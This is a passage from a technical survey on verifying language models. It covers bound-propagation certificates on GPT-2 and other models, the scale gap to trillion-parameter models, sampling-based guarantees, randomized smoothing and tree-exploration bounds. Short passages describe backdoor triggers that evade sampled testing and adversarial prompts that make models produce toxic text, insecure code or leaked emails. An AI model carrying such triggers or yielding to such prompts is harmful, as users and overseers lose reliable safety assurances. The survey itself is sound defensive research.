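An earlier version of the GPT-2 test, with a safety factor of 1.5, produced two false certificates. The method certified one case at a radius of 0.0005 and another at 0.001, but an attack then changed the next token in both. In each case, the top token's lead was below 0.012. The researchers raised the factor to 2, which removed the two false certificates and lowered the certified rate at a radius of 0.002 from 54% to 40%. They then found no false certificates among 450 combinations of input and radius on BERT-tiny and GPT-2. However, they chose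 the factor after seeing failures on the same kind of test, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be on new inputs.

The researchers defend the sampled term by comparing it with a bound on the same error that they can calculate without sampling. On a four-layer synthetic model, the sampled term was never more than 1.33% of this bound. That doesn't show that the sampled term is large enough, because the true error could be well above it and still be below the bound. The comparison mostly shows that a rigorous version's error term would be between 76 and about 2,000 times larger. The study reports no certified rates with the rigorous term.

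Some of the published certified rates also contradict the attack-tested rates by exceeding them. A second test on GPT-2's first layer checked whether a chosen position keeps at least 20% of the attention. At a radius of 0.005, the certified rate was 85.4% and the attack-tested rate was 44.8%. In at least 195 of the 480 cases, either the certificate was false or the two procedures tested different things. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method, because the attack found changes that the method had certified as impossible.

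This contradiction can't come from the sampled curvature term, because the first-layer method doesn't use it. The contradiction also casts some doubt on the 70.2% for GPT-2's first layer, which comes from the same experiment. In the fourth layer of the synthetic model, the certified rate for the most-attended position was 85% and the attack-tested rate was 80%, so at least two of those 40 certificates also conflict with the attack. The researchers' count of zero false certificates covers only the tests of model outputs.

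### Single layers of billion-parameter models

Ladner and Althoff work with larger models by verifying one component at a time. They study sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which researchers use to interpret language models. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the numbers that pass between two layers from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A transcoder does the same for the output of a feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately. Each feature has a label, such as "pathogen", that shows what the model seems to be computing, but the labels are useful only if the tool matches the model closely.

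Before proving anything, Ladner and Althoff attacked these tools on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, about 8 or 9 of the original features stayed in the top 20 after one word was replaced with a synonym, and about two stayed after the whole sentence was rewritten. Gemma 2's autoencoder was more stable, keeping about 15 after a synonym replacement and 10 after a full rewrite.

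Their verifier then bounds the largest mismatch. For a transcoder, it builds a network that subtracts the transcoder's output from the feed-forward layer's output, and searches for the smallest bound δ that it can prove on every number in the result. An attack gives a lower bound on the largest mismatch. For an autoencoder, the target is its own input, so the language model's weights affect the proof only through the choice of input set.

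For layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier typically proved that the autoencoder's error stays below 1, which is about as much as GPT-2's activations shift under a paraphrase. The proved limit was higher in later layers. The lower limit found by the attack rose with it, so the larger errors are real and not just a result of loose bounds. Training an autoencoder for layer 6 with the verifier's bounds in the loss cut the proved error by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to wording, since a single synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

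The method also works on autoencoders and transcoders for the larger models, including Llama 3.2 1B. But a proof about one component of a two-billion-parameter model establishes far less than a proof about the whole model. Ladner and Althoff could not pass the original set of sentences through the whole model, because the bounds become too loose to be useful and the model may be too large for one verification run. They instead ran sampled paraphrases through the model and drew a convex region around the results at each layer. Each proof assumes that the layer's inputs stay inside that region, but an unsampled paraphrase could produce numbers outside it.

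They propose to remove this assumption by verifying one block at a time. If every possible output of one block lies inside the input set already checked for the next, the separate proofs combine into one for the whole model. This doesn't work yet. For the layer 6 autoencoder, the input sets are about five times too small. Enlarging an input set also enlarges the next block's output, so the mismatch can move down the model instead of disappearing. Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining the blocks to keep their outputs in a smaller range, which would mean designing the language model partly for verification.

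### How far fully sound results reach

The largest whole language models with sound bounds that use no sampled terms are compact sentiment classifiers such as TinyBERT. These bounds cover changes to the embeddings of selected words. Like most verifiers, the methods that compute them ignore rounding error.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of their method that passes the full set through every layer without sampling. On the 1,218-parameter model, with four tokens and a radius of 0.01, it certified 85% of the second-layer attention cases, compared with an attack-tested rate of 87.5%. On a four-layer model of the same width, with a radius of 0.005, it certified 12.5% in the third layer and none in the fourth. On GPT-2, it certified none in the second layer with a radius of 0.001.

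Size weakened these bounds even in shallow models. At 265,000 parameters, the method took 54 seconds per input and gave output bounds 233 wide at a radius of 0.01 and 234 wide at a radius of 0.1. Since the width barely changed when the radius grew tenfold, the bounds probably come from the cap in layer normalisation rather than from the input.

Every positive result beyond the first layer of GPT-2 or GPT-2 medium therefore depends on sampling. The furthest result for a model's output covers GPT-2's next token at a radius of 0.001. The largest model with such a result is GPT-2 medium, where it covers second-layer attention on eight tokens at a radius of 0.0005. Sampling can support claims about how often failures occur, but it doesn't prove that none exist.

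In the one test at word scale, Zhang and colleagues took five paraphrases of a sentence and let the input vary along only five directions, one for each paraphrase. The resulting set extended up to 3,500 times as far as their usual box. Across three sets of paraphrases, they certified which position received the most attention in BERT-tiny's first layer in 43 to 57% of cases for one head and 0 to 57% for the other. Covering realistic changes of wording may therefore depend more on keeping the effective input dimension low than on enlarging the box, but nobody has yet propagated such a low-dimensional set through a model the size of GPT-2.

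## How many orders of magnitude separate verifiers from frontier models

No verifier has handled a whole frontier-scale model, so any estimate of the gap has to extrapolate from much smaller networks. The table gives rough estimates of the gap for a model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters.

| Measure | Compared with | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | VGG16, competition vision transformers, ACAS Xu | 4, 7 and 8 |
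| Running time for one eight-token input | A limit of 1,000 seconds | 2 to 9 |
| Memory for one coefficient matrix | One 80 GB graphics processor | 0 for 8 tokens, 3 to 4 for 1,000, 9 to 10 for a million |
| Perturbation radius | The smallest distance between two tokens | About 4 for one early layer, unknown for a whole model |
| Prompts covered by one proof | All 20-token prompts | 80 to 94 |

### Why a trillion parameters

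Most leading AI companies keep the sizes of their models secret, so the best public guide is open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026, the largest was Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 688 billion for A.X K2. Mistral's Large 4, released in October, has 1 trillion, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). A trillion is a round number near the middle of this range.

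Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and A.X K2 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for any one token. Many of their layers contain a large number of alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896, so it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion. Counting only the parameters in use would shrink the size gap by about one order of magnitude. That is reasonable for running time on a single token but not for memory, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens will probably use nearly every expert.

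### Which small network is the fair comparison

The size gap depends on which network one starts from.

| Network | Parameters | What verifiers have shown | Orders of magnitude to 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft controllers | 13,000 | Every competition property settled | 7.9 |
| Competition vision transformers | 76,000 | 123 of 200 instances proved | 7.1 |
| Airbus logistics network | 106 million | 4 of 10 problems proved | 4.0 |
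| GPT-2 | 124 million | Next token, using sampled error terms | 3.9 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 instances proved | 3.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | Second-layer attention, using sampled error terms | 3.4 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | Small ℓ2 changes to an image | 2.7 |

The vision transformers are the fairest comparison for a proof about a language model's output. They have attention layers, all their input values vary, and the verifier that proved 123 instances doesn't rely on sampling. By this comparison, the gap is about seven orders of magnitude. It may be somewhat smaller in practice, because the benchmark's designers chose the size of these networks, and 76,000 parameters isn't a measured limit.

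The gap from VGG16 is only four orders of magnitude, but VGG16 has no attention layers, and its specifications may cover only tiny changes to a picture. ACAS Xu is the better starting point for anyone who wants guarantees over a broad range of situations, since its properties cover whole regions of possible encounters between aircraft. The gap from ACAS Xu is eight orders. LipNeXt is closest in size to frontier models, but its designers built it to be certifiable, and no one has built a useful language model that way.

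A recent result on an Airbus network is more favorable to verifiers than most. Deshmukh and colleagues tested the network, which has 105.8 million parameters and assigns transport frames to flights, racks and production schedules. They let its 23,840 inputs vary by 5% and verified 4 of 10 sampled problems, in 2.6 seconds on average. They conclude that their tool scales to production-size models, but a sample of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. The same tool verified only 1% of images on a small CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.006, so the logistics problems are probably much easier for some reason other than size.

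### Running time

Zhang and colleagues took about 2,700 seconds to bound the second-layer attention of GPT-2 medium on one input of eight tokens. A trillion-parameter model has about 2,800 times as many parameters as GPT-2 medium. The same check on that model would take 88 days per input if the time grows in proportion to the parameter count, or 680 years if it grows with the square of the count.

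The measurements don't settle which exponent is right. Checks of a whole model's output took 0.7 seconds on BERT-tiny and about 18 to 22 seconds on GPT-2, which has 28 times as many parameters, so time grew nearly in proportion to size. For second-layer attention, time grew faster than size. It rose either 12-fold or 120-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium, depending on which of two published GPT-2 timings is correct. GPT-2 medium has less than three times as many parameters as GPT-2, so the exponent is either 2.4 or 4.6.

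| Starting point | Exponent | Time per input at 10¹² parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 next token, 22 s | 1 | 2 days |
| GPT-2 next token, 22 s | 2 | 45 years |
| GPT-2 medium attention, 2,700 s | 1 | 88 days |
| GPT-2 medium attention, 2,700 s | 1.5 | 13 years |
| GPT-2 medium attention, 2,700 s | 2 | 680 years |
| GPT-2 medium attention, 2,700 s | 2.4 | 14,000 years |

Counting operations suggests that the steep exponents are misleading. To bound second-layer attention in GPT-2, the method computes slopes for all 6,144 numbers that enter the layer, using one backward pass for each. GPT-2 medium needs 8,192 passes, each through a layer with about 1.8 times as many weights. The time should therefore rise 2.4-fold, but the measured rise was at least 12-fold. Most of the rise probably came from memory limits, different hardware or inefficient code. The output check is much faster because it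 needs slopes for only 20 candidate tokens.

Under the cost formulas for CROWN, cost grows as the 1.5 power of parameter count when a network gets wider and as the square when it gets deeper. Frontier models are both wider and deeper than GPT-2 medium, so 13 to 680 years is a reasonable central range for this program. Better software and hardware could bring the time below that range.

A rough count for Kimi K3 gives a much lower figure. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), each of the 16 chosen experts in a feed-forward layer computes 3,072 pairs of numbers, and a shared block computes another 6,144. If all 93 layers have this structure, eight tokens produce about 82 million numbers that need bounds. Full CROWN needs roughly one forward pass for each number, or 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations in total. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of the compute needed for human-level robustness implies that a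 leading 2024 graphics processor performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. One such processor would take about four days to run CROWN once on eight tokens. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would need 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take 25,000 of these processors a little over two days.

This count leaves out the attention scores, and nobody has written a program that runs CROWN on such a model. Still, a large AI company seems to have enough compute to do the arithmetic for a single pass.

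None of these times covers a full proof. The 2,700 seconds are for one of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers. Bounding attention in every later layer would take at least 23 times as long, and up to 276 times if the work for each layer grows with the number of layers before it. That is between 17 hours and nine days for eight tokens. All of these times would be longer if the verifier had to split a problem into cases.

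### Memory

CROWN's coefficient matrix has one row and one column for each number in a layer, and each layer of a language model holds a separate set of numbers for each token. Kimi K3's layers are 7,168 numbers wide, so a 1,000-token prompt produces about 7.2 million numbers per layer. The full matrix linking two such layers has 51 trillion entries and takes up about 206 TB. At a width of 12,288, it would take up about 600 TB.

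Prompt length matters more than model size here, because the matrix grows with the square of the number of tokens:

| Prompt length | One coefficient matrix for Kimi K3 | 80 GB processors needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tokens | 13 GB | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 206 TB | About 2,600 |
| 1 million tokens | 206 million TB | About 2.6 billion |

The last row is for the longest prompt that Kimi K3 accepts. Whatever the prompt length, the weights take about 11 TB as 32-bit numbers, which would fill the memory of about 140 processors.

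If each token draws only on earlier ones, about half the entries are zero and need not be stored. A verifier can also process the rows in batches, as Scepter does on VGG16. One row for a 1,000-token prompt takes 29 MB, so a single 80 GB processor could in principle work through the matrix in about 2,600 batches, using less memory at once but taking longer to run.

Splitting the model across more processors helps only if it also splits the coefficient matrices. For Kimi K3 with a 1,000-token prompt, the weights are less than 3% of the total including the upper and lower coefficient matrices, so splitting only the weights would save very little. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's method for splitting the matrices loosens the bounds in deep networks. They believe a hybrid could recover most of the lost tightness by exchanging more data between processors, but judged it wasn't worth the engineering effort.

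Large models often run with successive layers on different processors. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ruled this out for CROWN because each backward pass crosses every layer, so the processors would have to keep sending one another full weight matrices.

### Why more hardware doesn't tighten the bounds

A faster computer finishes the same bounding pass sooner but doesn't tighten the bounds, and their looseness can multiply from layer to layer. The table shows how much the looseness grows across GPT-2 medium's 24 layers and Kimi K3's 93 if every layer multiplies it by the same factor.

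| Growth in slack per layer | After 24 layers | After 93 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 10 times | 7,000 times |
| 1.5 times | 17,000 times | 2 × 10¹⁶ times |
| 2 times | 17 million times | 10²⁸ times |
| 10 times | 10²⁴ times | 10⁹³ times |

Measurements from small networks suggest that crude rigorous methods are near the bottom of this table. On Zhang and colleagues' four-layer synthetic transformer, at a radius of 0.005, the rigorous limit on the error from treating earlier layers as linear rose roughly tenfold per layer, from 1.15 for the second layer to 10.7 for the third and 125 for the fourth. The sampled estimate of the same error rose only three- to fivefold per layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin's method used IBP inside split blocks, adding two layers to their digit classifiers increased the shift in the bounds by a factor of 140 to 190, or 12 to 14 per layer.

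These rates can't continue to 93 layers, because layer normalisation caps the size of its outputs. At Kimi K3's width, the cap is about 85 before rescaling. Kimi K3's feed-forward layers are also capped, because each output of the function they apply is a product of two factors, one at most 4 in size and the other at most 25. These caps prevent bounds of 10⁹³, but a bound that reaches its cap is useless.

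Extra hardware can tighten bounds by allowing more case splits, but in the worst case a thousand times more hardware allows only about ten more. At tenfold growth per layer, even making the final bounds 1,000 times tighter would compensate for only three more layers. Reducing the growth per layer would help far more. Cutting it from a factor of 10 to 1.1 would tighten the final bounds by about 89 orders of magnitude over 93 layers.

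The published certificates allow a more modest estimate of how the usable radius shrinks with model size. On GPT-2 medium, Zhang and colleagues had to halve the radius, from 0.001 to 0.0005, to certify roughly the same share of second-layer attention cases as on GPT-2. If the radius halves with each 2.9-fold increase in model size, it falls to about 0.000003 at a trillion parameters. The two closest tokens in BERT-tiny are 0.030 apart, about 10,000 times that radius. This extrapolation rests on two models and on certificates that aren't sound. It also assumes that the method keeps only 128 input directions at every size, which loosens the bounds more and more as models grow. It covers one early layer, so the gap for a whole model's output is probably larger.

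### One prompt out of 10⁹⁴

Even if a verifier could do for a frontier model what it does for GPT-2, each proof would cover only a small box around one prompt. The box would contain no other real text because it is smaller than the distance between tokens.

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257²⁰ possible 20-token prompts, or about 10⁹⁴. Newer models often have larger vocabularies. A.X K2's has 163,840 tokens, which allows about 10¹⁰⁴ prompts of 20 tokens and about 10⁵²¹⁴ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

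Larger input sets would help, but not enough to cover every possible prompt. One of Ladner and Althoff's synonym sets contains about 10¹⁴ sentences when each of 20 words has five options. Even if a verifier could prove a property for such a set in one run, covering all 20-token prompts would take about 10⁸⁰ runs.

Most of these prompts are gibberish, but a security guarantee would have to cover them because attackers don't have to write plausible text. Even if only plausible text mattered and each position had just ten plausible tokens, 10²⁰ prompts would remain. Checking them one at a time, at one proof per second, would take about three trillion years.

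Agarwal and colleagues point out that a sound verifier that can run the model but not inspect it must, in the worst case, try every prompt. A verifier that uses the weights doesn't face this limit, since one proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as the ACAS Xu proofs do. So the 94 orders of magnitude are a gap in coverage, and the work needed to close it could be far smaller. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that practical verification needs input sets whose structure a verifier can exploit, such as those defined by a formal grammar.

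### Testing the extrapolation on known results

We can test this kind of extrapolation by predicting a known measurement from those on smaller models. Zhang and colleagues took 0.7 seconds for second-layer attention on BERT-tiny and either 22 or 220 seconds on GPT-2. A power law through these points predicts 65 or about 1,350 seconds for GPT-2 medium, but the actual time was 2,700 seconds, which is 41 or 2 times the prediction. That is a large error for a model less than three times the size of GPT-2, and a trillion-parameter model is 2,800 times the size of GPT-2 medium.

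The same study has a second series, for the method that passes the input set through every layer of small synthetic transformers without sampling:

| Parameters | Time per input | Width of output bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.4 s | 2.0 |
| 4,500 | 0.7 s | 12.8 |
| 17,000 | 1.0 s | 9.5 |
| 67,000 | 1.8 s | 105.9 |
| 265,000 | 54 s | 233 |

A power law through the first and fourth rows predicts three seconds for the largest model, but the actual time is 18 times longer. Fixed overheads probably make up much of the time on the small models, so the real growth shows only in larger ones. If so, extrapolating from small networks will tend to underestimate how hard frontier models are to verify.

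Frontier models also contain components that none of these measurements cover. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small change in the input can change which experts the router picks, so the verifier has to consider each possible choice. Kimi K3 makes about 93,000 routing decisions for a 1,000-token prompt if every layer has a router. If 1% of them were uncertain between two experts, there could be up to 2⁹³⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁸⁰. An eight-token prompt would have only about seven uncertain decisions and 128 combinations, so results on short prompts could be badly misleading about longer ones.

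Kimi K3 also replaces ordinary attention in 69 of its 93 layers with a form that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. A verifier's errors could therefore accumulate across tokens as well as layers. No one has measured whether this is better or worse for verification than ordinary attention.

The choice of networks also makes the estimates optimistic. The competition's rules favour benchmarks that current tools can handle, and many of the strongest proofs elsewhere are for networks produced by certified training, which frontier developers don't use. However, the GPT-2 next-token check ran research code on a single processor core, so more spending on hardware and programming could shorten the running times considerably.

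### What could bend the curves

Larger clusters could probably close most of the running-time and memory gaps for a single bounding pass on a short prompt. A thousandfold speed-up would cut 88 days to about two hours and 680 years to about eight months. Nobody has published a test of either of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's methods on more than two processors, so it is unknown how well verification would run on thousands.

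Better relaxations matter more, because they reduce the slack directly. On GPT-2, Ataei's bounds on whole attention heads were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN's. If that advantage persisted as the bounds passed from layer to layer, it could reduce the growth per layer, and the benefit would compound. Ataei tested the heads separately, so the results don't show whether it does. At tenfold growth per layer, a method that made only the final bounds 20 times tighter would let a verifier handle little more than one extra layer.

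AI could speed up both kinds of work. The clearest example so far is Vibecheck. According to Ladner and colleagues, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. In the 2026 competition, it finished behind only α,β-CROWN, which builds on a long series of research papers, and ahead of 11 other tools, including PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

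Wehbe and Bak also entered nnenum, an older verifier from the same group, which came 11th. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nnenum ran without a graphics processor and on only half of the regular track's benchmarks. Bak is an experienced verification researcher and one of the competition's organisers, so Vibecheck doesn't show what an AI model would produce without expert direction.

Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, including bound propagation, zonotopes and adjustable ReLU slopes. Its developers describe only its branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". The result therefore shows that AI can greatly reduce the time needed to build a competitive verifier, but not yet that it can change how the difficulty grows with network size, which frontier models would require. A stronger AI model might find a better relaxation or a faster algorithm, and NP-completeness doesn't rule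 this out. We can't tell from current measurements how likely that is or how large the improvement would be.

### Published estimates

Few researchers have estimated the size of the largest network that verifiers can handle. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of malicious behaviour hidden in a model's architecture, puts the limit at roughly 10⁷ parameters. Beyond that, according to the survey, verifiers time out or produce bounds that are far too loose. By this estimate, a trillion-parameter model is five orders of magnitude too large, which is within the range of four to seven derived from VGG16 and the vision transformers.

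The figure works better as a rule of thumb than as a ceiling. α,β-CROWN proved properties of VGG16, which is 14 times that size, but left more than a third of the vision-transformer instances unsolved on networks less than a hundredth of that size. According to the survey, a malicious compiler can also add hidden behaviour while converting a verified model into the program that runs. A proof for a full-size model would therefore still depend on trusting that conversion.

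The limit is much lower for tools that verify a network's actual code, including rounding. Manino and colleagues found that networks of 64 to 512 neurons are at the upper end of what such tools can handle, and that the share of problems solved fell below 10% on problems involving whole networks. Counted the same way as before, Kimi K3's feed-forward layers contain about five million neurons for a single token, which is four orders of magnitude more, and the gap grows to seven orders for a 1,000-token prompt.

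Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic. They call closing the gap between certified and attack-tested rates on GPT-2 medium "an engineering exercise" and expect to do it by keeping more input directions or computing the products in attention more efficiently. They may be right about the slack that comes from dropping directions, but neither change replaces the sampled error term with a rigorous one. On their four-layer model, the rigorous term grew about tenfold with each layer.

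## Statistical guarantees from sampling a full-size model

Anyone who can run a model can test it on randomly chosen inputs and count the failures. With enough runs, the count gives a statistical guarantee, which bounds how often the model fails under a stated input distribution, with a stated confidence. Model size affects only the compute needed for each run, so these guarantees are already feasible for frontier-scale models.

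### Three million runs for one failure in a million

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. If p were 3/n, this chance would be about e⁻³, just under 5%. A tester who sees no failures can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million at that confidence takes about three million runs without a failure.

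Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra runs. If n runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n at 95% confidence, 4.6/n at 99%, and 6.9/n at 99.9%. A single failure in the sample raises the 95% limit only to 4.7/n. But ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs.

The table gives estimated computing times on one leading 2024 graphics processor, with 1,000 tokens per run. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so each run takes about half a second.

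| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed | GPT-2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 seconds | 26 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 31 minutes | 18 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 22 days | 49 years |

The runs don't depend on one another, so 25,000 processors could finish Kimi K3's three billion runs in about 17 hours. In practice it would take longer, because generating text one token at a time uses processors less efficiently. A program or a person must also judge every answer, and the bound covers only the failures they detect.

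### Why a clean record doesn't cover an attacker

The bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. If the phrase is rare enough in ordinary prompts, the model can pass three million tests and have a true failure rate below one in a million on such prompts, but an attacker who knows the phrase can make it fail every time.

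Ordinary changes in use can also invalidate the bound. Suppose all the failures occur on medical questions, which make up 1 in 10,000 test prompts but 1 in 100 prompts after release. A failure rate of one in a million then becomes one in 10,000. Even a change of settings matters. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled answers to one prompt and saw no harmful ones at a temperature of 0.7, but four at 1.0. (A higher temperature makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often.)

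When many input values can vary, random samples rarely land in a small failure region. Marzari and colleagues calculate that the lowest neuron value among n samples is within Δ of the true minimum with probability at least 1 − exp(−n·c·(Δ/L)ᵈ), where d is the effective input dimension, L is the neuron's Lipschitz constant, and c depends only on d.

The exponent d makes this bound useless for images. Suppose a network fails only within 0.1 of one point, well inside a box with sides of length 1. Random sampling needs about 95 samples for a 95% chance of hitting that region if the network has two inputs, 57,000 if it has five and 12 billion if it has ten. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs. An attack can often find failures that random sampling would miss, because it follows the network's gradients towards them.

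### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a statistical guarantee that holds even against an attacker, at least for small changes to an input. It holds no matter how the attacker chooses the change, because the randomness comes from noise that the defender adds.

A smoothed classifier adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ for each colour value, and the network classifies a noisy copy as "cat" with probability p, where p is more than half. The most common label then stays "cat" for every change to the picture with an ℓ2 size below σΦ⁻¹(p), which is called the certified radius. A standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.32.

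This formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the inputs that the network labels "cat" from the rest. Only noise perpendicular to the boundary can move a copy of the picture across it. This happens with probability 1 − p, so the boundary must be Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the picture. If an attacker moves the picture to the boundary, half the noisy copies fall on each side and "cat" loses its majority.

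Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method counts votes and uses a lower confidence limit. If all n copies vote "cat", p is at least about 1 − 6.9/n with 99.9% confidence. This caps the radius even for a perfect vote:

| Noisy copies | Largest radius, as a multiple of σ | With σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

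A thousand times more runs raises the cap by only 77%. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the copies harder to classify.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced the standard version of randomized smoothing in 2019, using 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. They certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by first removing the noise with an image generator. LipNeXt's deterministic certificates cover 41.2% of pictures at a radius of only 0.14, but each takes a single run. At 100,000 runs of 1,000 tokens each, smoothing a model like Kimi K3 would take about 14 hours of processor time per input. The guarantee covers the majority vote over noisy copies, not the underlying network, so the deployed system must also use such a vote.

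*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that certifies nearly ten times as fast, with much higher certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with changes measured by the sum of their absolute sizes, its certified accuracy is 81.0% at a radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method the paper lists. The method calculates how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network, so its figures, unlike those from a plain vote count, depend on how good that approximation is.

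The ℓ2 radius need not shrink as inputs get larger, but a radius of r spread evenly over d values allows each to change by only r/√d. A radius of 0.5 therefore allows a change of 2.3 brightness steps per value in a CIFAR-10 image and a third of a step in an ImageNet image. For each of the 7.2 million numbers that represent a 1,000-token prompt in Kimi K3, the allowed change is about 0.0002.

Attacks on smoothed models usually do less damage than the certificates allow. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), robustness under attack exceeded certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 points. The paper attributes the large margin to its cautious confidence limit, which uses only 200 noisy copies. Some of the margin probably also arises because the researchers designed the attacks against a different model and left out inputs that the detector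 misclassified even before the attack.

### Exploring the tree of possible answers

Language models usually choose each token at random, so a single prompt can lead to many answers. One forward pass gives the exact probability of every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. A verifier can therefore explore a tree of answers and add up their exact probabilities. The size of this tree depends on the vocabulary and the length of the answer, not on the number of parameters. But the tree is far too large to explore fully, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁶⁰² answers of 128 tokens.

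In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) kept only the most likely tokens at each step. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on continuations of 2 to 10 tokens. For example, they calculated a 3.65% probability that Mistral-7B would use male-associated language within five tokens of "The player won because". The tree of continuations had about 255,000 states, and the calculation took 13 hours.

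This 3.65% is a lower limit on the true probability, because at each step the researchers kept tokens only until their probabilities added up to 80% or they had 15 tokens. After five steps, the tree may cover as little as a third of the total probability, or even less where the 15-token cap applied. With the same settings, the tree for Gemma-7B, a model of similar size, had only 94 states. The computation needed depends much more on how predictable the model's text is than on the model's size.

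*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the answers it has not explored. The program always expands the most likely unfinished answer and checks each finished answer against a rule. In the paper's example, a model answers a request to list files with a shell command, and the rule forbids commands such as "rm", which deletes files. After eight forward passes, answers with a total probability of 58% have passed and answers with a total of 9% have failed. The remaining 33% is unresolved, so the true failure probability lies between 9% and 42%. These limits are certain for the given prompt, rule and sampling settings.

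The experiments covered five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 adversarial prompts per task. For toxic text and insecure code, the limits were 32 tokens per answer and 2,500 forward passes per prompt. In the table, a prompt is "risky" if the program proved that the failure probability was above 10%, and "safe" if it proved that the probability was at most 10%.

| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
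|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The number of forward passes didn't rise with model size. On toxic text, the program used 511 per prompt on the 70-billion-parameter model and 595 on the 12-billion-parameter model. Each prompt took about two minutes.

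Wadhwa and colleagues report that their program found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. But the sampling method added up the exact probabilities of the distinct answers it drew, which is a slow way to show that failures are common. An ordinary confidence interval would often need fewer runs than either method. If 7 of 10 sampled answers were toxic, the failure rate would exceed 39% with 95% confidence, after at most 320 forward passes. Exploring the tree, however, gives a certain result that anyone can reproduce exactly.

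Exploration is much worse at showing that failures are rare. On toxic text, between 22% and 39% of the probability remained unresolved on average. At each step the program drops the least likely tokens, which hold up to about 1% of the probability, and over 32 steps this alone can leave more than a quarter unresolved. To prove a failure rate below one in a million, the program would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability. Three million samples without a failure would show this at 95% confidence.

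The two approaches can also be combined. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a large set of prompts that combine requests with adversarial instructions. In the privacy task, a prompt was risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection. For each model, at least 42% of the whole set was risky, with 95% confidence. In the insecure code task, the lowest bound for any model was 27%.

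Longer answers need a similar mixture of sampling and exploration, because the number of likely branches grows with length. For two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, the researchers sampled the reasoning and explored only the final answer. Among the cases where the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer still had a proven failure probability above 10% in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

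### Failures that sampling doesn't see

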